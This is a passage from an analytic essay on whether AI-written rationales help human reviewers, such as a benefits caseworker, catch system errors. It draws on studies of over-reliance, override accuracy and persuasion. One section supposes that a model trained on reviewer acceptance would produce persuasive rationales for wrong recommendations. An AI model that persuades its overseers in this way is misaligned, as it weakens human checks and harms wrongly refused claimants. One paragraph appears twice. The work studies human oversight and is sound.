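The caseworker doesn't need a faithful explanation to decide one claim correctly. If a rationale leads her to good evidence, it makes no difference to this claimant whether the system used that evidence. Faithfulness matters more to people who want to challenge or repair the system. If the claimant's postcode lowered his score but the rationale cites his walking distance, he will dispute the wrong fact, and the agency won't find out that it is penalising a neighbourhood.

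People may not decide any better even when they learn what drives a system. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, ran an experiment on lending in which some explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers. Participants who saw this were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan reads this avoidance as wilful ignorance, and it faded when he hid the borrowers' demographics or framed the explanations as purely financial.

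Overriding a suspect recommendation can also be a mistake. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people shown task-relevant explanations.

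*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations because they could not examine COMPAS, a real system for predicting reoffending, closely enough to know its biases. Simulation let them control how biased each recommendation was. A parole board using a commercial product has no such control and would have to trust that the explanation is accurate.

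### A maze and a forecast

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Being easy to understand or spelling out the system's reasoning is not enough. Fok and Weld wanted to account for the many experiments in which explanations had failed to help, and they argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system provides.

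A maze is the clearest exception. Finding the way out unaided may take several minutes, but if an AI recommends an exit and draws the route to it, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They don't have to know how the AI found the route or how often it is right.

Suppose the AI predicts that the warehouse worker will be fit for work within a year, and gives 300 words of reasons. The caseworker can check his age, diagnosis and prescriptions against the file, but the forecast may be wrong even if all of them are correct. To judge the forecast, she would have to weigh the same facts herself, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. Even then, she would have to wait a year to learn whether the forecast was right.

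Most benefit decisions fall between the two. She can check "He can walk 200 metres", but "this indicates substantial remaining mobility" is a judgement. So Fok and Weld's condition is too strict if it means that only a complete check is worth having, because a partial one would have caught the error in this claim. But a partial check can only expose a bad rationale, not confirm a good one. If she verifies four correct facts, she may feel that she has verified the conclusion too.

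Researchers have also found in maze experiments that some explanations reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five such experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money they could earn. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they would gain, and that many earlier explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because they hardly made checking easier.

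Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. People could check the AI's work by doing the reading task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation, which was just as hard. Vasconcelos was not surprised that they simply accepted the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) offers a less flattering account, based on the theory that people mostly think in quick, habitual shortcuts. On that view, the reviewer takes the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without evaluating what it says, and the remedy is to make her think, for instance by having her decide before she sees the recommendation. The accounts differ on what an agency should fix first. If reviewers are choosing to save effort, easier checks and better incentives should help, but if they are acting out of habit, they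 may not read a page reference.

At the benefits agency, the wish to save time could explain a lot by itself. The system is wrong in 5 per cent of claims, so the caseworker has to check 20 recommendations, on average, to find one error. If each check takes six minutes, she spends two hours on every error she finds. A good page reference that cuts the check to one minute reduces this to 20 minutes. If the developer reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, she spends ten hours on six-minute checks for every error she finds, and a sensible person with a quota may well stop checking.

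### 228 screeners and GPT-4

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half of them in a first screening. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, used this screening to test how written rationales affect the people who read them. The AI was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

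The experiment covered 48 proposals, drawn at random from 531 submitted to a competition on health equity. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions between them. Only 72 of the screeners were staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve, although later press coverage calls the screeners experienced evaluators. Another 113 were business undergraduates in Washington state, and 43 came from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates.

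Each screener worked in two of three conditions. In the "human-only" condition, screeners saw no recommendation. In the second, they saw GPT-4's verdict on each of five criteria, and in the third, the verdicts came with rationales of around 200 words. All screeners had the full application and could open an AI-written summary of it, so even the "human-only" condition included some AI.

GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning for each criterion, then a short explanation, then the percentage chance that the proposal met the criterion. Lane and colleagues treated anything below 75 per cent as a failure. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it to suit the organisers' aim of rejecting more than half of all submissions. The threshold produced 20 recommendations to pass and 28 to reject. The rejections therefore depended partly on the organisers' need for a shorter list, which a rationale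 about a proposal's merits would leave out.

Three of the criteria were fairly objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, whether it addressed the question and whether it used technology. The other two were more subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

| Recommendation | Agreement with no AI shown | With the recommendation only | With a rationale as well |
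|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The first column shows how often people reached GPT-4's conclusion without seeing it. A bare recommendation had a large effect, and the rationale added only two percentage points overall. The rationale made a difference of about 12 points when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, but no significant difference for other recommendations. Unaided screeners passed 68 per cent of proposals, compared with 62 per cent for those given bare recommendations and 57 per cent for those also given rationales.

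The pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument quite well. A screener can look up whether a prototype exists, so 200 more words of explanation shouldn't change much. It is harder to check whether a proposal deserves an expert's time, and there the explanation had an effect. However, unaided screeners disagreed with about three-quarters of GPT-4's subjective rejections and only about a fifth of its passes, so the subjective rejections also left the most room to change minds. Recommendations without rationales removed 47 per cent of the disagreement over passes but only 27 per cent over subjective rejections. Adding rationales raised the second figure to 42 per cent. Screeners may have resisted unexplained rejections, and the rationale may have overcome most of that resistance.

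The AI affected the overall decisions of MIT Solve's expert screeners about as much as those of the students. Boussioux said in *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an interview with the Foster School of Business, that the experts examined the suggestions more critically, looking for evidence for or against them, but ended up agreeing most of the time.

Apart from any persuasive effect, the rationales may have led screeners to agree by using up time in which they would have found reasons to disagree. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal, and screeners took about as long in all three conditions. Five 200-word rationales take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so anyone who read even half of them had much less time for the application. The caseworker with 12,000 words of rationales a day has the same problem.

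Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the recommendation. This suggests some people used the rationale as a list of things to verify, as defenders of explanations hope people will. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to click more, and screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 would have had a reason to look for support.

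### Whether the decisions got better

Screeners' agreement with GPT-4 is good only if GPT-4 was right. A funding competition has no known correct answers, so Lane and colleagues used the judgements of outside experts as the standard of quality. Successive versions of the work differ on how well the screeners did.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners given AI recommendations did better than unaided screeners, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve on bare recommendations. In the paper's 2024 draft, screeners with bare recommendations chose better proposals than both other groups. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues also report in the 2025 version that people with AI were 19 per cent more likely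 to agree with it, which probably means 19 percentage points, going by the draft's figures.

The latest revision is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes its finding that bare recommendations improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance." *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone, says decisions were compared with the verdict of four human experts. By that standard, people with rationales let through fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more good ones.

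All three versions therefore show no improvement from the rationales over a bare verdict. They differ on whether people with rationales still did better than people with no AI, and neither answer is safe to rely on. The standard is also debatable, since four experts might share their profession's tastes and undervalue an unusual idea.

The 2026 revision attributes the result to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. Wright quotes its explanation that narratives cause this loss by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification." The 2025 version found that people agreed more when the rationales were persuasive and when the rationales for different criteria were consistent. That consistency is weaker evidence than agreement among five witnesses would be, because one model produced all five rationales from the same application,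 and a misreading could have affected them all.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to benefits. A benefit claim has a legal test and usually a clearer right answer than a funding application, so a caseworker should have more to check. But the phrases that decide many claims, such as "substantial remaining mobility", look more like MIT Solve's subjective criteria than its objective ones. The errors that the rationales encouraged were wrongful rejections, which in a benefits office can leave a disabled man without money.

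### Catching fewer errors and scoring higher

A reviewer's accuracy can stay the same, or even rise, while she gets worse at catching the system's errors. For example, the caseworker might review 1,000 claims, of which the system gets 950 right. If she sees recommendations without explanations, she might wrongly override 4 per cent of the correct ones (38) and catch 40 per cent of the 50 wrong ones, missing the other 30. She would then make 68 errors and be right in 93.2 per cent of claims.

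If persuasive rationales then make her more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, she might override only 2 per cent of the correct ones, or 19, but catch only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, leaving 45. Her errors would fall to 64 and her accuracy would rise to 93.6 per cent, which a manager would see as an improvement, even though she would catch five of the system's errors instead of 20.

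With a weaker system, the same change in her behaviour leads to many more mistakes. If the system is right in only 700 of the 1,000 claims, she makes 28 wrong overrides and misses 180 errors when she sees bare recommendations, for a total of 208 mistakes. When she also sees rationales, she makes 14 wrong overrides and misses 270 errors, for a total of 284.

Rationales can therefore seem harmless or helpful when tested with an accurate AI but do harm with a less accurate one, even though readers respond to them in the same way. To learn how its rationales affect its staff, an agency has to count correct and incorrect recommendations separately. The first example is also awkward for anyone who wants a human in charge, because if she had signed everything unread, the agency would have made only 50 errors, fewer than she made with either kind of help.

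### What the pooled studies found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to these results.

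In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between two options and researchers could score each choice as right or wrong. He measured effects as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

People who had AI recommendations with explanations scored 0.52 higher on this scale than people with no help. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the helped group would do better than about 70 per cent of the unaided group. Most of this benefit came from the recommendations, because people who also had explanations scored only 0.09 higher than people with recommendations alone. The average person with explanations would do better than about 54 per cent of that group, where 50 per cent would mean no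 effect.

The small figure may still be too high. Explanations added 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, such as those whose researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups. In low-risk experiments, explanations added 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Haag removed the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was narrowly short of statistical significance.

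There was no clear difference between the kinds of explanation. Feature weights added 0.11, similar past cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals subtracted 0.02, but these differences were well within the range of chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual, which describes what would have to change for the system to give a different result, may help someone who is learning how the system behaves but only slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly.

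Haag's comparison of explanation types does not include written rationales. He also left out experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, because people carry over what they learn from one condition to the next. That rule would exclude the MIT Solve experiment. So the pooled result can't confirm what Lane and colleagues found about rationales, but it makes their finding less surprising, because explanations that are more plausibly faithful than GPT-4's also did little to improve accuracy.

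These averages also don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. An effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations made them accept more good advice and more bad advice in amounts that cancelled out, as nearly happened in the benefits example.

### Length, fluency and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. The gap between estimated and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence in each answer.

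The effect of length is worrying because a developer can make explanations longer with almost no effort. The effect probably reflects a rule that works well with people, who usually have more to say about things they know. An official needs at least an afternoon to write three pages on a claim, but a language model can do it for any claim in seconds, so readers can no longer judge from the length how much work went into the decision.

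Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old, and evidence from 2026 is more limited. PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, a machine-written summary of a more recent experiment, reports that narratives increased reliance on AI predictions without significantly improving accuracy. The more persuasive narratives may also have made people slower and less able to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The pattern is the same as at MIT Solve, but this task had right answers. The summary deserves less weight than the experiment itself.

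In an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin conditions with AI help. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the results indicate that adding an explanation to the recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations, because users may find the mere presence of an explanation too persuasive. The participants could check the explanation against the image, but a caseworker who has read only the rationale has nothing similar to check it against.

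### More persuasive models

Current models are better at persuasion than GPT-4, whose output at MIT Solve was not especially geared towards persuading anyone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Such results don't transfer directly to the benefits office. A canvasser succeeds by getting a donation, with no record of whether the donor was right to give. The caseworker can check a recommendation against a file and a legal test. She also has a duty to be impartial, and may have read enough rationales to recognise their patterns. A model that drafts decisions isn't instructed to persuade her, but a developer might naturally measure its success by how often reviewers accept its drafts. Training the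 model on that measure would reward persuasive rationales for wrong recommendations as much as for right ones.

Other differences make her easier to persuade than a donor. Most people are wary when a stranger asks for money, but she expects the agency's own software to inform her. She reads only one side of the case, since the claimant isn't there to reply. Disagreeing also takes more time than signing, and perhaps a written justification. Persuasion tests show how current models can change a listener's opinions, but not how persuasive they are when the listener can open the file, or how many reviewers with a quota of 40 would open it.

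Newer models should also make fewer mistakes, which would leave fewer for a caseworker to miss. If the agency's system improved from 95 to 99 per cent, only ten of every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. A caseworker who catches 40 per cent of errors with bare recommendations and 10 per cent with rationales would miss six and nine respectively, down from 30 and 45. But the three extra claimants would each receive a refusal or an underpayment with a well-written explanation, and they would have to persuade an appeal judge who has read it.

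## What explanations leave out, and whether people can supply it

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out what the reviewer most needs to know, such as the doctor's letter in the warehouse worker's claim. People who defend human review usually have gaps like this in mind and expect the caseworker to fill them. To do so, she must notice that something is missing, find it, and be right often enough when she acts on it.

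People who defend human review usually expect the caseworker to fill gaps like this. To do that, she has to notice that something is missing, find it, and be right often enough when she acts on it.

### Five things missing from the refusal

Some relevant facts are missing from the software's data. The doctor's caveat is in the file but not in the software's record of it. Other facts may not be in the file at all, such as that the man can walk 200 metres only on his son's arm, which the form has no box for. The caseworker needs the whole file to find the doctor's letter, and she needs to make a telephone call to learn about the son. She also needs some sign that a fact is missing, because she can't spend her 12 minutes searching every file for something that may not exist. A list of the pages the software did not use would probably help her more than further explanation of the pages it did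 use.

A system that learned from past grants and refusals can recommend only a grant or a refusal. The agency's rules might also allow the official to award the benefit for six months, or to ask the doctor for a fuller report before deciding. An explanation that compares granting with refusing makes those look like the only choices. To think of a third, the official has to know the rules well. To choose it, she also needs a way to enter it on the screen and a quota that doesn't count a postponed claim against her.

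The explanation also omits how someone weighed competing values. Suppose the score of 0.41 is the estimated probability that the man qualifies. A threshold of 0.50 then treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. If they are not, the agency should choose the decision with the lower expected harm, which is the probability that the decision is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if wrong. At 0.41, the agency should grant if a wrongful refusal is more than 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44, times as bad as a wrongful grant. Many people would say that denying a disabled man his income is worse than wrongly paying him by more than that ratio. If they are right, the system's own estimate should have led it to recommend a grant, even without the doctor's letter.

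Feature weights explain the score but not the threshold. The caseworker would need to know the threshold, who chose it and why, and have the authority to depart from it. It is doubtful whether she should have that authority, because if every caseworker applied her own ratio of harms, two people with identical files would get different results depending on which caseworker handled their claim. It is better for her to report a bad threshold than to override it in individual claims.

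An explanation of a single output also leaves out reasons to doubt the model itself, such as a shortage of training examples of this injury or a change the agency made to the form last spring. The caseworker would need recent error rates for claims like this one. Her own experience is a poor substitute. If the system's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, her 40 daily claims would contain four errors on average instead of two. If she catches 40 per cent of errors, she would notice 1.6 a day instead of 0.8, and could easily mistake the increase for a bad week. An agency with 100 such caseworkers could detect the change by counting the errors they catch, which would rise from about 80 a day to about 160.

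Finally, there may be reasons to treat this claim as an exception even if the system has all the facts. The software lowered the man's score because he had not seen a specialist for eight months. In most claims, a long gap probably suggests that the condition has eased. If his surgeon has told him that nothing more can be done, it suggests the opposite. To recognise this, the caseworker has to know why a gap usually counts against a claimant and ask whether that reason applies to him. The explanation "No specialist appointment in eight months, −0.08" doesn't include the reason. She also has to resist exceptions that merely feel compelling, because almost every claimant has something unusual about him.

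### How good her overrides have to be

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides. Without her, the accuracy is 1 − e. With her, it is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + ec.

She improves on the system only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which means

c/f > (1 − e)/e.

| System's error rate | c/f must exceed | If she corrects half the errors, f must stay below |
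|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

Over half of her overrides have to be right. This becomes harder as the system improves, because fewer of its recommendations are wrong.

The caseworker who saw bare recommendations caught 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overrode 4 per cent of correct recommendations, a ratio of 10. That is well short of the 19 she needed with a system that is wrong in 5 per cent of claims. If the system were wrong in 30 per cent of claims, she would need only 2.3, and the same skill would make her a valuable reviewer. The ratio shows whether she helps or harms, but not by how much. A reviewer with a ratio of 5 who rarely overrides recommendations can do less damage than one with a ratio of 10 who often overrides them.

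*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33 and 48 per cent of incorrect system advice. They therefore corrected between 52 and 67 per cent, which is some evidence of how large c can be. If a system was wrong 5 per cent of the time, such physicians would improve on it only if they wrongly overrode less than about 3 per cent of its correct advice.

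The formula assumes only two possible outcomes, so reversing a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. If she can also award the benefit for six months, she may replace one error with another, so c should include only the changes that give the right answer.

It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, recommended refusals and recommended grants need different standards. If 5 per cent of each are wrong, her ratio has to exceed 3.8 (19/5) when she overrides refusals and 95 (19 × 5) when she overrides grants.

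At an agency with these figures, her ratio of 10 is high enough to justify having her review refusals but not grants. Among 1,000 recommended refusals, 50 are wrong, and at five points each they do 250 points of harm. She corrects 20 of them but wrongly grants 38 other claims, which reduces the harm to 30 × 5 + 38, or 188 points. Among 1,000 recommended grants, 50 are also wrong, but at one point each they do only 50 points of harm. She corrects 20 of them but wrongly refuses 38 people who qualify, which raises the harm to 30 + 38 × 5, or 220 points.

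That advice depends on how the agency set its threshold. If the agency had already lowered it because wrongful refusals are worse, fewer of the remaining refusals would be wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, she would need a ratio of about 20 even for refusals, which she would again fall short of.

### People who override too much

A non-profit in Ghana recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six essays, graders score each essay from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and anyone with at least 18 points can attend a day of interviews and mock teaching. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. The first used human grades to decide who advanced, and the second used GPT-4's. In the third, graders recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's and then entered a final one. The interviewers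 didn't know which procedure had selected an applicant.

| Procedure | Reached 18 points | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders alone | 59.3% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| Graders who saw GPT-4's grades | 65.3% | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 88.8% | 38.0% | 25.8% |

The last two rows add the estimated effects, adjusted for differences between applications and graders, to the results for graders alone. GPT-4 alone raised hiring by about 11 percentage points. The gains from assistance were small and could easily be due to chance. When graders' first grades differed from GPT-4's, they declined to adopt its grade 81 per cent of the time. They declined more often when GPT-4 had given the higher grade (87 per cent) than the lower one (45 per cent).

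GPT-4 did well partly because it gave higher grades than people did and sent almost nine in ten applicants through to interview. This takes up interviewers' time but doesn't lead to bad hires, since the interviewers still choose and the organisation leaves places empty when it finds too few good candidates. To account for this, Awuah and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked applicants under each procedure. Among the top 50, GPT-4's choices were 17 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those of graders working without it. But its choices were not significantly better than those of graders who had its help, whether in the top 50, 30 or 10. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 ranked applicants better than people working alone. It is weaker evidence that graders made the ranking worse when they overrode GPT-4, because the overrides may mainly have rejected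 more applicants.

The graders' decisions depended partly on whether AI had written an essay, which the official criteria left out. About 60 per cent of applicants had used a language model to write at least one essay. As graders read more applications, they seem to have learned to recognise these essays and to trust them less. They departed from GPT-4's grade about 8 percentage points more often on AI-written essays than on others. In half of the applications where graders saw GPT-4's grade, they also saw its rationale. The rationale made them follow the grade more often, but only on essays written without AI.

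The graders noticed a fact the system ignored, which seems to be what human review is for. But marking applicants down for using AI to write their essays improves hiring only if those applicants turn out to be worse candidates. The graders can have had little evidence about that, because ChatGPT had been widely available for only a few months. They were also inconsistent. Two people grading the same essay gave the same grade 44 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 repeated its own grade about 80 per cent of the time. Some of their disagreement with GPT-4 must have been closer to random variation than to a considered objection.

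Overconfidence can have the same effect. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had about 1,500 people each judge whether 30 statements were true. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia pages. Participants saw the AI model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They could also search the web, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, so people seemed to add almost nothing.

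People improved some judgements a lot and made others much worse. When GPT-4o put the probability that a statement was true at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, although the estimate gave them no help. When the estimate was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people trusting their own information too much, and very little to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true.

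### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

If people improve decisions when the system is uncertain and worsen them when it is confident, the obvious design is to let the system decide the cases it is confident about and give people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this design and several alternatives on a new group.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
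| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a simpler three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people did better than having people review all of them. It also took less of their time, about 20 seconds per statement on average instead of 45, because people never saw the statements the AI decided. With the cases divided, showing people the AI's estimate added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

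In a benefits office, the caseworker would then get fewer claims and more than 12 minutes for each. She should see doubtful results such as the warehouse worker's score of 0.41. However, the range of 33 to 69 per cent applies to that fact-checking task, and an agency would have to find its own.

But he would reach her partly by luck. The misread walking distance lowered his score by 0.14. If it had lowered the score by 0.30, to 0.25, the system would have refused him automatically and nobody would have opened the file. A confident score shows that the recorded facts point in one direction, but it can't show whether the record is complete. Sorting by confidence therefore works well for finding claims with mixed evidence but poorly for finding those with missing evidence. It also doesn't address whether claimants have a right to a human decision even when a person would be less accurate.

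Better models leave less for people to contribute. In a revision from August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would send people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They did not run a new experiment, but assumed that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the older one's.

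### People who look for confirmation

Other reviewers fail in the opposite way. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to judge a model that knew more than they did. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with the language model GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers asked it directly, the model had got three of each person's four questions right.

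Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, still below the model's 75. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so c was 37.5 per cent. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18 per cent of the model's correct answers. The ratio of these two rates is 2.1, but with a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, they needed a ratio of 3 to match its accuracy.

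The figure of 37.5 per cent overstates people's ability. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model changed its answer and argued for the correct one. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. That took skill, but it depended on the model contradicting itself, so it would work less often with a more consistent model.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research each question online, probably more time than a caseworker would have. GPT-4 was again right on three-quarters of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. The same was true of recruits who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect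 that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 per cent of the time, about the same as the 106 participants with AI help. Two of the ten did better than all 106, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to show that the AI made anyone do worse.

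Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer did worse. The best results may have come from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things with newer models. The caseworker's advantage over the system is therefore more likely to come from what she can find out about this claimant than from knowing more about medicine or law.

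People tend to keep the view they already hold, which could explain both why the graders in Ghana resisted good advice and why Recchia's freelancers grew surer of bad advice. The graders had recorded their own grades before they saw GPT-4's. The freelancers knew little about the subjects, so they adopted the model's answer and then found reasons to believe it. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure of this, but if it is right, the order in which a reviewer sees things should matter.

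### Judging before seeing the answer

If the caseworker reads the file and records her decision before she sees the recommendation, she forms a view that the rationale has not shaped, which should raise c. It may also raise f, because she then has her own view to defend.

The assisted graders in Ghana worked in this order, and they usually kept their own grades. Knowing that help was coming, they spent about 10 per cent less time on the first reading, but the whole process took 13 to 17 per cent longer than grading without AI. Because all the assisted graders judged first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better if they had seen GPT-4's grade at the start.

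A trial compared physicians who formed a view before seeing an AI's answer with physicians who saw the answer first. The blog post *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the trial, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. By this account, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent, and forming a view first did not improve performance. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, the physicians who formed a view first were right 52 per cent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time.

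The study included only 48 physicians, so a gap of that size may be partly due to chance, and 38 per cent were still in training. The researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the final stage, so the physicians' first judgements may have been poor. If they had only two answers to choose from, every mistaken first judgement would have matched the AI's wrong answer and seemed to confirm it. The result is a reason not to rely on judging first when the reviewer's own evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that judging first is harmful in general.

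The trial's findings on whether people notice that a system has become unreliable are more worrying. Neely reports that only six of the physicians (12.5 per cent) said without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly. These physicians saw a far steeper decline than any caseworker is likely to see.

Judging every claim before seeing the recommendation would also use up the time the agency bought the system to save. The caseworker could instead decide a few randomly chosen claims each day without seeing the recommendation. A senior colleague could then examine the claims on which the caseworker and the system disagreed, and the agency would learn which of the two tends to be right, and about what. It would not learn about errors that both had made.

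### Evidence for both answers

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed that decision-support systems stop making recommendations. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person considers possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each. For the warehouse worker, it might list his daily painkillers as evidence for granting the claim, and the 200 metres and the missing appointment as evidence for refusing it, leaving the caseworker to reach the conclusion herself.

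This could help with some of the omissions. If she could enter her own idea, such as that his walking varies from day to day, the system could search the file for evidence and find the doctor's letter. She could also test an option that nobody had built into the software. But this wouldn't settle how she should weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful grant, or produce a fact that is in no document.

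The experiment with GPT-3.5 came close to testing this. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments by a language model, one for each possible answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. The benefit was clearer on questions the model itself got wrong, where people who had read both arguments were more accurate. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on questions the model got right. In terms of the formula, the arguments seem to have raised c without raising f, which few other remedies have done.

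The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. An earlier experiment that used language models as judges found a loss when the model was right. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, mainly because they were less sure of a model that was usually correct. The same could happen in a benefits office. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, two equally fluent arguments would make most claims look more doubtful than they are. Evidence with page references would be safer than arguments, because the caseworker can check it.

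The freelancers' experiment tested a more modest kind of help by also giving half of them a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Such a list helps a reviewer only if its writer knows where the errors are likely to be.

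### Making it harder to sign

Deliberate friction is a step that slows the reviewer down, such as a delay before the recommendation appears or a note she has to write before accepting it. *To Trust or to Think* reports that such designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

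Many offices could easily require extra work at the wrong step. If a caseworker can sign with one click but has to write a paragraph to override, she will override less often, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. That may improve accuracy if the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, because few overrides would be justified, but it would leave many errors uncorrected if the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time. When a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant, it makes sense to require the caseworker to write a paragraph before signing a refusal.

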